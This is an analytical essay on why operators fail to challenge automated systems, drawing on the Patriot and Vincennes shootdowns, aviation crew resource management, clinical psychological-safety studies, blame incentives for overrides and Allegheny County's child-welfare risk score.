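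US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the main combat phase of the war. Nine succeeded against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because he includes a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery, injuring no one.

The 18% is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target. We can't use it to estimate how likely Patriot was to misclassify a given friendly aircraft, because that would depend on how many friendly flights it tracked without engaging. With only 11 engagements, one more or one fewer mistake would change the percentage a lot.

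### How the Army came to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading investigation records, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

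The shootdowns didn't surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had written a paper on what research about automation implied for air defence, and had urged system and training developers to be careful with automatic mode, but he "got nowhere". After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

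This is Hawley's own account, and people remember best the warnings that came true. But his claim is fairly modest. He writes that his profession is good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often.

The paper had also remained unpublished. When Hawley later reviewed 20 years of official human-factors assessments of Patriot, he found no discussion of operators' loss of effective control or their lack of expertise, the two problems that mattered most in 2003. He includes his own profession in the criticism. Someone in the Army had seen the danger, but the documents that decision-makers used to judge whether the system was ready didn't include the warning.

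The Army made it harder for Patriot crews to question the system. After 1991 it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Operational tests showed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training and procedures didn't cover this. Hawley quotes a description of Patriot's organisational culture as one of "trusting the system without question".

The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up their equipment, by mastering a routine. Their units then assessed them on the same drills, so good results convinced both crews and commanders that the crews were ready for combat. Such drills train crews to respond correctly to whatever symbol appears, but give them no practice in deciding that the symbol is wrong. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal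 for crews with such limited training.

Personnel policy made matters worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions and then moving them on. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that just becoming competent at a job like this takes several years of full-time work, and that the Army's personnel system made it hard to keep people in one position that long.

Hawley's account of what the Army taught is convincing. The RAF board described the training in nearly the same terms, although the British and American investigations weren't fully independent because they shared evidence. It is less clear how much difference better training would have made, because nobody compared units that had learned to trust the system with units that had learned to question it, and even a sceptical crew would have had very little information about the Tornado.

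### What changed after 2003

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force first responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This stopped the friendly-fire incidents but largely took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

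The Army then added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as the improvised standby arrangement without the dangerous side effect. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions higher up the chain of command, and tested a battalion-level coordination centre because two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement on their own.

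Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training, and to show trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system isn't always right. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen an aid fail went on to check it more carefully, which suggests that training on realistic failures was a sensible choice.

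Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still hadn't substantially lengthened training, and that operators still didn't stay in post long enough to become proficient. His team had worked with the air-defence school to demonstrate a course that used experienced operators as instructors and gave trainees deliberate practice, with positive results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more.

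In tests of a major software upgrade in 2006, Hawley again saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and conditions likely to cause them, far too often. The request to release the upgrade mostly left out the human problems. The Army's rules encouraged this omission. The programme manager had to produce a plan for fixing any equipment fault that a test exposed, but evaluators could only report training faults to the training commands and couldn't require them to respond.

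### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system protects ships in much the same way as Patriot protects ground forces, and Kahn and colleagues find that the two have very similar automation. Both can identify aircraft automatically or leave identification to the operator. They can also select threatening targets and either wait for a person to fire or fire automatically unless a person intervenes.

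The Navy uses this automation differently. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify an object on an Aegis ship's radar, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automated mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises them to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that doesn't reply. The manual presents training as never-ending. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions, while the Army favoured the machine's.

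The same manual weakens the contrast a little, because it requires sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and there is still no correct IFF reply. That rule would have led to the same conclusion about the Tornado. The Navy's doubt depended on enough time, other aircraft to send and enough people to check, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had little of any of these.

Three years before that manual, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook a climbing airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

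The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including that the aircraft was climbing. The crew nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian, but Ding describes only the altitude data as correct. The crew were also under great strain. They had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

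Investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", a tendency to read new information as confirming the attack one already expects. Ding also describes explanations that involve the machine. The display didn't indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out during a battle by comparing altitudes from different moments. They may also have confused the aircraft's decreasing distance with its altitude.

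Aegis may also have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending.

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. That reading seems doubtful, because no evidence here suggests that the crew saw and understood the correct altitude but decided not to believe it. More likely, they misread the data or never had the right figure in front of them. The case does show that human-centred doctrine doesn't prevent a disaster when people can't easily get the evidence they need. Adding more people didn't fix this either, because several crew members made the same mistake of reporting that the aircraft was descending.

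Comparing Patriot with Aegis shows that organisations can use similar machines in different ways. An army that gives its operators little say could choose to give them more. But the comparison can't show which approach causes fewer accidents, because there is no matching count of how often Aegis crews engaged a target or correctly held their fire. The accidents also happened 15 years apart, on land and at sea, against different expected threats, and with different amounts of time to decide. Some of the evidence for the Navy's sceptical training comes from a manual it wrote after the Vincennes accident, which may reflect lessons from the accident rather than what the crew had learned beforehand.

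Researchers could run a fairer test by putting crews from both services through the same simulated attacks, with false tracks and friendly aircraft mixed in, and varying how much time the crews had. They could then count wrong shots and missed threats under each doctrine.

### Culture or software

Hawley's remedy for Patriot draws on research into high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, partly by staying alert to small signs of failure. His examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and flight operations on aircraft carriers. Such organisations learn from failures and let authority shift to the people with the most relevant expertise. In 2017, Hawley judged that Patriot units were still not high-reliability organisations.

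The theory has limits, some of which Hawley acknowledges. People find it hard to stay wary all the time, and several of the model organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with the rest of their service. Ding adds that researchers often studied military operations outside combat, where safety competed less with other goals. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because researchers identified organisations by their good safety records and then credited the culture they found there. Testing the theory would require looking for the same habits in organisations with bad records.

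Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators get a proper chance to comment only during testing near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. As a result, operators get confusing displays, developers don't learn how people will really use the system, and known faults remain.

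His clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure. In the last days of the 1991 war, a Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot had failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. The computer had been running for more than 100 hours, according to a government report that The Register (2004) quotes. Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer that long without restarting it.

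More scepticism would not have helped the operators at Dhahran much, because they had no wrong classification to question. Ding's further claim that a better organisational culture couldn't have prevented the accident seems too strong. The specialists knew that long running times were harmful, and the crews knew how long they were running the system. In practice, learning from failure consists largely of getting such groups to share what they know. Ding makes a good point, however, that high-reliability research concentrates on the organisation that operates a system and tends to leave out the contractor that builds it.

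The 2003 shootdowns support parts of both explanations. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but developers didn't correct the problem and the Army didn't include it in operators' training. Ding reports that the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that Patriot's known IFF deficiency had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. He concludes that even operators with more experience could have done little with so little time and information. But the RAF board found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which suggests that the Army's emphasis on firing early made a difference.

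Hawley is not entirely on one side of this argument. He also criticises the waterfall process, and says changing it is even more daunting than the technical work of fitting automation to people.

Ding's evidence is four case studies, and he acknowledges that each involves several causes. Three are accidents. The fourth is a success, in which an Air Force team repaired the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul within 12 hours with the help of its users. But scheduling flights is very different from deciding whether to fire a missile, and one successful mission can't establish that software developed this way is safer in general. It would help to know how many systems the military has developed by the waterfall method without a serious accident.

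The two explanations mostly concern different stages between a wrong output and its correction. Better development would produce fewer wrong classifications and give operators a display that makes the remaining ones easier to spot. Training and command affect whether an operator who has a doubt will hold fire, and whether a superior will support her. Where developers already know about a fault, fixing it should come first, since a fix doesn't rely on anyone being alert. But a software correction can take years to reach the field, and until then crews at least need to know what the fault is.

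### What defence policy asks of operators

Official policy tends to require human control but gives little guidance on disagreeing with the system. Hawley writes that American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but nobody clearly defined the term. Developers and commanders felt they could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his experience, the rule had little effect on how the Army developed or used these weapons.

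Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 defence directive on dependable AI, applies five ethical principles, including clear human responsibility for AI systems and an appropriate understanding of those systems among the people involved. Both would help an operator challenge an output, but neither would be enough on its own. A lieutenant may know that she is responsible and understand the system's weaknesses, and still not know whether her commander will back her if she holds fire on a reported missile that turns out to be real.

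Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly review their policies to keep up with what a system can do. The Defense Science Board came closer to teaching doubt directly. As Hawley quotes it, the board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises" and operators to have more awareness and control of each engagement. More than a decade later, Hawley was still seeing the errors of 2003 in operational tests, particularly when crews met unexpected situations they had not been trained for.

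## Why people who doubt stay silent, and what gets them to speak

People who suspect an error often keep it to themselves. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 airline cockpit and cabin crew about times when they could have spoken up. The crew members had stayed silent about half the time. If people overseeing an automated system stayed silent at that rate, about half the errors they noticed would go unreported.

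The survey relies on memory, and it covers speaking up in general, not just doubts about automation. It probably misses doubts that people dropped too quickly to think of themselves as staying silent. Even so, half is discouraging, because airlines had been training crews to speak up for decades by then.

### Why silence is often the easier choice

The crew members said they stayed silent mainly because they feared damaging relationships, feared punishment and were under operational pressure. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) add, from other research, that people also worry about embarrassing themselves and doubt whether what they know is right.

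A rough calculation shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a nurse is 40% sure that a recommended dose is wrong, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the doctor will act if she objects and is right. Speaking up then has a 20% chance of correcting an error. The other 80% of the time, she interrupts a busy colleague without correcting anything, because either the dose was fine or the doctor ignored her. She also bears most of the consequences of a mistaken objection, while most of the benefit of a correct one goes to the patient.

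Uncertainty about her own knowledge lowers the 40%, and expecting that nothing will come of speaking up lowers the 50%. Possible embarrassment and reprisals give her more to lose by speaking up. Better training might help with her knowledge but wouldn't do much about a doctor who never listens.

People seldom consciously weigh the risk of speaking up. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, describes beliefs about that risk as tacit, meaning that a team takes them for granted. In her earlier study of hospital teams, one nurse explained that because the drugs were toxic, nobody was afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake. A nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!" Both worked at the same hospital, so hospital policy can't easily explain the difference.

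The authority gradient, the difference in rank that makes it harder for a junior to contradict a senior, affects most of these reasons. A junior has less reason to trust her own judgement and more to lose by annoying her boss. Bienefeld and Grote found the most silence among first officers, who are second in command of the aircraft, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew. Pursers outrank the other flight attendants, so low rank can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps it matters more that first officers and pursers both deal directly with the captain. Reasons for staying silent also differed between groups, so Bienefeld and Grote recommended separate remedies for each.

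### Edmondson's 51 teams

The first nurse's team, unlike the second's, had psychological safety. Edmondson studied psychological safety in work teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The teams worked in sales, management, production and new product development.

Edmondson first observed eight teams and interviewed some of their members, then wrote a questionnaire in language they would understand. Its questions covered, for example, whether the team held mistakes against people and whether it was safe to take a risk. The questionnaire was completed by 427people from 51 teams, who also rated their team's performance and its learning behaviour, meaning how much its members asked for help, sought feedback, talked about errors and tried new things. She separately asked 135 managers who received the teams' work to rate the teams.

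| What was rated | Who rated it | Correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | Team members | 0.80 |
| Learning behaviour | Outside managers | 0.60 |
| Performance | Team members | 0.72 |
| Performance | Outside managers | 0.47 |

The outside managers' ratings deserve more weight because people who like their team may give it high marks for everything, which would inflate the correlations among their own answers. The link between psychological safety and performance is weaker when outside managers rate performance, but still fairly strong. The correlation is 0.47, so psychological safety statistically accounts for about 22% of the variation in their ratings.

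Edmondson thinks that psychological safety improves performance indirectly, by making people more willing to learn in front of one another. Her statistical analysis fits this account. Teams also tended to feel safer when they had good coaching from their leader (a correlation of 0.63) and adequate support and resources from the company (0.70). But she measured all of these at about the same time, and a team may also come to feel safe because it is doing well.

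She expected people to admit errors when they believed that the team wouldn't reject them and that it could make good use of the information. But once she allowed for psychological safety, teams' confidence in their own abilities was not related to learning behaviour. Futility could still matter, because her questions were about what the team could achieve, whereas an operator who thinks speaking up is pointless usually doubts that someone more senior will act.

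None of these teams supervised a dangerous machine, and "performance" mostly meant satisfying customers. The study gives good reason to expect that operators will admit doubts more readily in a psychologically safe team, but we can't infer from it how many more wrong outputs they would correct.

### Doubting a machine in front of colleagues

Doubting a machine is probably easier than doubting a captain if the operator can quietly ignore the machine, because it can't take offence or write a bad appraisal. A nurse can override an alert privately by dismissing it and carrying on with her plan, but if she tells the team that the alert looks wrong, she is challenging it openly.

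Only the private override avoids most of the social risk. To challenge the machine openly, the nurse may have to contradict a doctor who has just agreed with it, or a manager who fought to buy it. *The AI Colleague* (Yuh, Cho and Lee, 2026) points out that a phrase like "the algorithm says" can shift authority within a clinical team. People can gain authority by citing the machine, even though it has no rank itself.

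The difference matters to the organisation because a private override may protect today's patient, but the nurse on the next shift will see the same bad alert and nobody will have warned her about it.

Bienefeld and colleagues observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with an AI system, a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. All of them had used it at work for at least six months. They worked in 45 teams of four, and each team had to diagnose and treat a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. Observers recorded each time someone looked up information on the ventilator, asked a colleague for information, or voiced a doubt about what another team member was saying or doing.

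The researchers then tested whether doubts came straight after one of these other actions more often than chance would predict. A z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant. In the better-performing half of the teams, people voiced doubts right after consulting the ventilator more often than chance would predict (z = 5.09), but in the other half they did not (z = 0.87). Doubts followed a question to a colleague less often than chance would predict, though this result was significant only in the better-performing teams.

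Better teams voiced about 5.7 doubts per 20 minutes, compared with 4.7 in the other teams, a difference that could easily be chance. So the result is about when people spoke up rather than how often.

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people feel safer raising a doubt when they can attribute it to the machine, because they are less likely to lose face. Another possibility is that skilled clinicians find more in the ventilator's data and also treat patients better. The figure after questions to colleagues may be low partly because someone who has just asked a question usually waits for the answer. The researchers only observed the teams, so they can't separate these explanations.

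The clinicians in this study also used the ventilator to challenge one another, but nobody measured whether they would challenge the ventilator itself. If it had been wrong, using it to challenge a colleague could have made the team more likely to accept its error. Bienefeld and colleagues raise a related worry that people who "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own.

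Two recent surveys asked nurses more directly about resisting or accepting AI. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was introducing software that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for their notes. The researchers classed the nurses as over-trusting (27%), balanced (41%) or resistant (32%). The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts and reported the least psychological safety.

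That second finding is partly a product of the method, because Clej and colleagues formed the groups from six measures of the nurses' work and wellbeing, including psychological safety. A separate, more informative analysis of all the nurses still linked lower psychological safety with a stronger intention to override after adjusting for other factors. Alert fatigue, the numbness that comes from seeing too many alerts, had the strongest link with that intention.

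The survey is consistent with the idea that nurses dismiss bad alerts in private because they are afraid to complain about them, but it doesn't test that idea. Clej and colleagues asked nurses what they would do in written scenarios and had no records of what they did on the ward. They also collected all the answers at one time. An exhausting ward with too many alerts could instead make nurses both less trusting of their colleagues and less patient with software.

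We also cannot tell whether the resistant nurses were wrong. In one scenario, the software flags a stable patient as high-risk and the nurse proceeds with her own plan, which may be the right decision. "Resistant" is also a strong word for most of these answers. On a scale from 8 to 40, override intention averaged 18.9 among nurses with high alert fatigue and 9.4 among those with low alert fatigue, so even the high-fatigue group's average was below the midpoint.

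*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 emergency nurses at nine hospitals in Shanghai that used the same AI triage system. The system suggested how urgent each patient's case was, and the nurse made the final decision. Psychological safety meant feeling able to use the system, question it or report concerns about it without being blamed. Nurses who felt safer in this sense had a more favourable attitude towards the AI (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), and those with a more favourable attitude were more willing to keep using it (0.63).

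Both surveys link psychological safety with acceptance of the system, but this doesn't necessarily mean that staff who feel safe question it less. Someone who can safely say that a triage level looks wrong also has less reason to avoid the system, so acceptance and open challenge could rise together. Jiang and colleagues measured how nurses felt about the system and whether they intended to use it, but not how often they questioned it.

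Oddly, the hospital a nurse worked at accounted for none of the variation in psychological safety in the Shanghai data. Edmondson says we can speak of a team's psychological safety only when its members hold similar views. Jiang and colleagues measured each nurse's own perception, which is reasonable but may not capture the team climate that the original theory describes.

An experiment could test whether senior colleagues silence doubters or change their minds. Researchers could give clinicians the same wrong recommendation, have a senior colleague endorse it in half of the cases, and count separately those who quietly ignore it and those who object aloud. If the endorsement mostly reduced spoken objections, rank would be keeping doubters silent. If it reduced both, the endorsement would have changed people's minds as well as their willingness to speak.

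### Crew resource management

Aviation has tried hardest to train people to speak up. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the island of Tenerife and 583 people died. According to HuffPost, less experienced members of one crew were apparently reluctant to contradict their captain. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The captain hadn't checked the remaining fuel against the time and distance to the airport, and the first officer didn't voice his concern in time.

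Accidents like these led airlines to develop crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. It covers briefings, communication and decision-making as well as speaking up. It also teaches captains to invite objections, because speaking up does little good if the captain treats it as insubordination.

The best-known figures on the problem come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. Of the 302 errors investigators identified, 70 were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70 failures. The NTSB had named 53 of the unchallenged errors as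 causes of the accidents.

Some kinds of error went unchallenged far more often than others:

| Type of error | Number made | Left unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the aircraft's situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The NTSB offers a persuasive explanation of why first officers may stay silent. A first officer who thinks the captain should abandon a landing is questioning the captain's judgement, and may fear that saying so will sound like a challenge to his authority. A reminder to switch on the transponder is easier to give because nobody can dispute it.

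Timing also makes it harder to speak up. Of the 28 tactical errors that nobody challenged, 20 were failures to act. Unlike a wrong action, a failure to act gives the first officer no clear moment to object, and the first officer can keep hoping that the captain will correct the problem himself. Operators who watch automation face a similar difficulty when a system fails to raise an alarm.

The accident records didn't show whether a first officer had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Some of the 70 failures therefore happened earlier, in noticing or judging the error, and assertiveness training would not have helped with them. The NTSB also studied only flights that ended in accidents. We don't know how often first officers caught captains' errors on safe flights, so we can't work out how likely a typical first officer was to speak up.

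The same caution applies to two other figures. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although pilots usually take turns and captains fly about half of all flights. This would make sense if juniors monitor seniors poorly, but the NTSB declined to draw any conclusion from it. Of the 15 accidents with the relevant records, 11 happened on the first day that the captain and first officer flew together. Strangers may find it harder to speak frankly, but the study has no figure for how many ordinary flights have newly paired crews.

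By 1994 many airlines ran CRM programmes voluntarily, and the NTSB wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to make them compulsory. The FAA's guidance described three parts:

1. Crews learn the ideas through lectures, group exercises and videos.
2. They practise as full crews in realistic simulated flights, and instructors go through recordings of their performance with them.
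3. Instructors and managers keep reinforcing the same behaviour during later training and ordinary flying.

The second part is the most useful for someone who already knows she should speak up. She has to find the words, say them to someone who outranks her, and see what happens, which she can't do in a lecture. The third part has to convince her that the airline really wants her to speak up.

### Rules that oblige people to speak

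A rule that requires people to speak up can remove some of the awkwardness that remains after training. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork programme from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes a "two-challenge rule". As Yuh and colleagues describe it, any team member with a safety concern must voice it at least twice, and must escalate if nobody acknowledges it.

Suppose a nurse thinks an AI system has wrongly classified a patient as low-risk. She tells the doctor, who replies that the score is fine. She repeats her concern and adds the reason, perhaps that the patient has become confused since the last reading. If the doctor still doesn't respond to the point, she calls a more senior colleague. Everyone on the ward has learned to follow this rule, so her second attempt is less likely to seem stubborn, or the phone call disloyal.

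The rule most helps people who would otherwise give up after being dismissed once. It does less for those who never make the first challenge, which is probably the step people fear most. Its effect also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. If a doctor says "noted" and changes nothing, the nurse would have no further duty under a loose reading of the rule.

Yuh and colleagues want teams to question an algorithm's output as routinely as they question a senior colleague's plan. They are writing about medical education and report no trial of the rule with AI. The rule would also need some adjustment. Software that gives the same answer twice hasn't considered the objection, so both challenges have to go to a person. A nurse on a ward may have several minutes for this procedure, but a Patriot crew with ten seconds doesn't have time for a second challenge.

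Stop-work authority goes further and lets workers of any rank halt a job that seems dangerous. The most famous version is the cord that Toyota installed above its assembly lines. A worker who sees a problem pulls the cord to call a team leader. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops.

Toyota's cord has an advantage over a bare right to stop because pulling it begins as a request for help, so the worker doesn't have to be certain or accuse anyone. People also pull it for small faults, which makes using it ordinary. Operators need an intermediate step like this for mild doubts, and the Patriot tactical director in 2003 had none.

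The comparison with a factory is limited because stopping an assembly line is expensive but safe. Stopping a Patriot battery could let a real missile through, and switching off a ventilator could kill the patient. In such cases the organisation has to choose a safe fallback, such as manual ventilation, before it can tell people to stop whenever they are in doubt.

Airline crews have a fallback like this when landing. In a go-around, they abandon the approach, climb away and try again. Airlines set points during the approach at which speed, descent rate and configuration must be within limits, so crews don't have to rely on a vague feeling that something is wrong. Yet the NTSB found 16 failures to go around in the accidents it reviewed, and in eight of them the approach was outside those limits. Overconfidence and commitment to a plan can apparently keep crews from following even a clear rule.

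### Changed attitudes and changed behaviour

Attitudes are the easiest thing for CRM training to improve, and the least convincing evidence that it changes what people do. The FAA told airlines, based on its own research and NASA's, that attitudes improve after initial training but tend to return to their former level without effective reinforcement. A questionnaire on the last day of a course would measure attitudes when they are most favourable.

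The evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. The crews Bienefeld and Grote studied still reported staying silent in half of the relevant episodes, long after CRM had become familiar. This shows that an industry can spend decades training people to speak up without making it the normal response, though the crews might have stayed silent far more often without the training.

The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at accidents involving major US airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of the 169 accidents that the NTSB investigated in detail. In at least a third of those, or about 15 accidents, the GAO judged that the pilots hadn't correctly used CRM principles. Better teamwork might have helped in these cases, but the count doesn't measure what the training achieved, because it leaves out flights on which CRM prevented an accident.

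Passenger deaths on US airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures that the NTSB quotes. We can't tell how much of this fall, if any, was due to CRM, because aircraft, navigation and air traffic control were changing too.

A fair trial would randomly assign crews or wards to receive the training straight away or later. Observers who didn't know which group was which would record who spoke up about planted errors. Researchers would need to repeat the observations months later because attitudes fade quickly. Accidents are too rare to be the main outcome in a trial of ordinary size, but errors that reach the patient or the runway are more common. Counting objections alone wouldn't be enough, because a captain can ignore them.

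There is a stronger case for simulator practice and regular reinforcement than for a one-off course, because the FAA's guidance gives a specific reason to expect its effects to fade. The argument for the two-challenge rule and the stop cord rests mostly on how plausibly each one addresses a particular reason for silence.

### Whether a team can feel too safe

Critics of psychological safety worry that it makes teams comfortable and slow, or that managers will use it as a substitute for competence. Edmondson partly agrees. She says that learning behaviour takes time without guaranteed results, and that it could reduce efficiency in teams that do highly routine work with little need for improvement.

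Supervising automation fits her argument awkwardly because the work is nearly always routine. A crew that debated every correct output would soon be unable to do its job. Open-ended discussion fits most naturally before and after the work, when a team can go over false alarms, odd displays and what each person would do about them. During the work, people may only have time for a few short, practised phrases.

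Edmondson responds to the criticism that psychological safety makes people too comfortable by saying that it means neither permissiveness nor constant good cheer. She also distinguishes it from group cohesiveness, since people in close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. These distinctions are fair, but they only clarify what the term means. A manager who tries to build psychological safety can still end up with a friendly team in which nobody wants to spoil the mood.

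Feeling safe doesn't make people sceptical of machines, either. In the Romanian survey, the nurses who reported the most psychological safety were in the group that Clej and colleagues called over-trusting. That label may be unfair, because the researchers had no data on the alerts' accuracy and so couldn't know how much trust was too much. These nurses were also less tired and less distressed than the others. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a happy, secure team will monitor its software.

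The worry about competence is the more serious one. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. Its operators doubt 14 of the wrong outputs and 49 of the 980 correct ones. If they voice 60% of their doubts, they raise about 38 challenges, of which about eight are justified. If psychological safety improves and they voice 90% of their doubts, they raise about 57 challenges, of which about 13 are justified.

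The organisation catches more errors, which may well be worth the extra work. But in both cases only 22% of the challenges are justified. To raise that percentage, operators have to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If training halved the number of mistaken doubts, about 36% of challenges would be justified, and the people who receive them would have more reason to keep listening.

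## Authority, time, targets and blame

An operator who spots errors reliably and doesn't mind contradicting people can still have good reasons to accept the system's output. Her employer may count overrides against her, require a manager's signature for each one, or give her so many cases that she has no time to check any of them. Unlike the fear of annoying a colleague, these pressures come from the organisation's procedures and performance reviews, which it can rewrite. That ought to be easier than changing how a team treats dissent.

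### When an override is worth the risk

Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability p that an output is wrong. If she follows a wrong output, she gets an amount of blame f. If she overrides a right one, she gets an amount o. Nobody blames her in the other two cases. Her expected blame is p × f if she follows the output and (1 − p) × o if she overrides it, so overriding is the safer choice for her when (1 − p) × o < p × f. Rearranging gives

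p > o / (o + f)

In an invented example, an operator receives 9 units of blame for a needless override and 1 for following a wrong output. If she only wants to avoid blame, she overrides when she is more than 90% sure the output is wrong. But her organisation loses 9 units when an error gets through and 1 when she overrides needlessly, so it should want her to override whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%.

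When an output has between a 10% and a 90% chance of being wrong, the operator expects less blame for following it, but the organisation expects a smaller loss if the operator overrides it. At 60%, for example, the organisation loses an average of 5.4 units if the operator follows the output and 0.4 if the operator overrides it. The operator expects 0.6 units of blame for following it and 3.6 for overriding it.

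| Invented case | Blame for a needless override (o) | Blame for following a wrong output (f) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Both kinds of blame doubled | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| More blame for following errors | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Less blame for needless overrides | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both changes together | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of o to f, so a manager who gets tougher on all mistakes in the same proportion does not change it. This may be one reason general appeals to accountability achieve so little.

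Effort also raises the threshold. If every override takes the operator an extra amount of effort c in forms, phone calls or waiting, whether or not she turns out to be right, the threshold becomes (o + c) / (o + f). Once c is as large as f, which takes only one unit of paperwork in the starting example, the threshold reaches 1 and she has no selfish reason to override even when she is certain.

The starting numbers are extreme, but in many workplaces overriding the system probably does attract more blame than following it. An override leaves a record with someone's name on it. If she follows a wrong output, the error may never be discovered, and if it is, she can blame the machine. Because f is the blame she expects, it is small when discovery is unlikely, even if the official penalty is severe.

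Most people care about more than avoiding blame. A nurse or social worker may accept a good deal of blame to keep someone from harm. The formula describes the pressure an organisation puts on its staff, and some of them will resist it.

### Supervisor sign-off in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the family. If the software gives a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child will end up in care, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

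A software fault let researchers see what workers did when the score was wrong. The system miscalculated some of its inputs, often returning a zero where a family had a history, so the screen sometimes showed a higher or lower score than the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

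Workers declined to investigate 34% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it only because of the fault, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

The workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had understated, compared with around 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those with understated risk and 15% of the others. We don't know what caseworkers would have found in the homes nobody visited.

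Before the tool was introduced, the workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified, so they weren't simply ignoring the tool.

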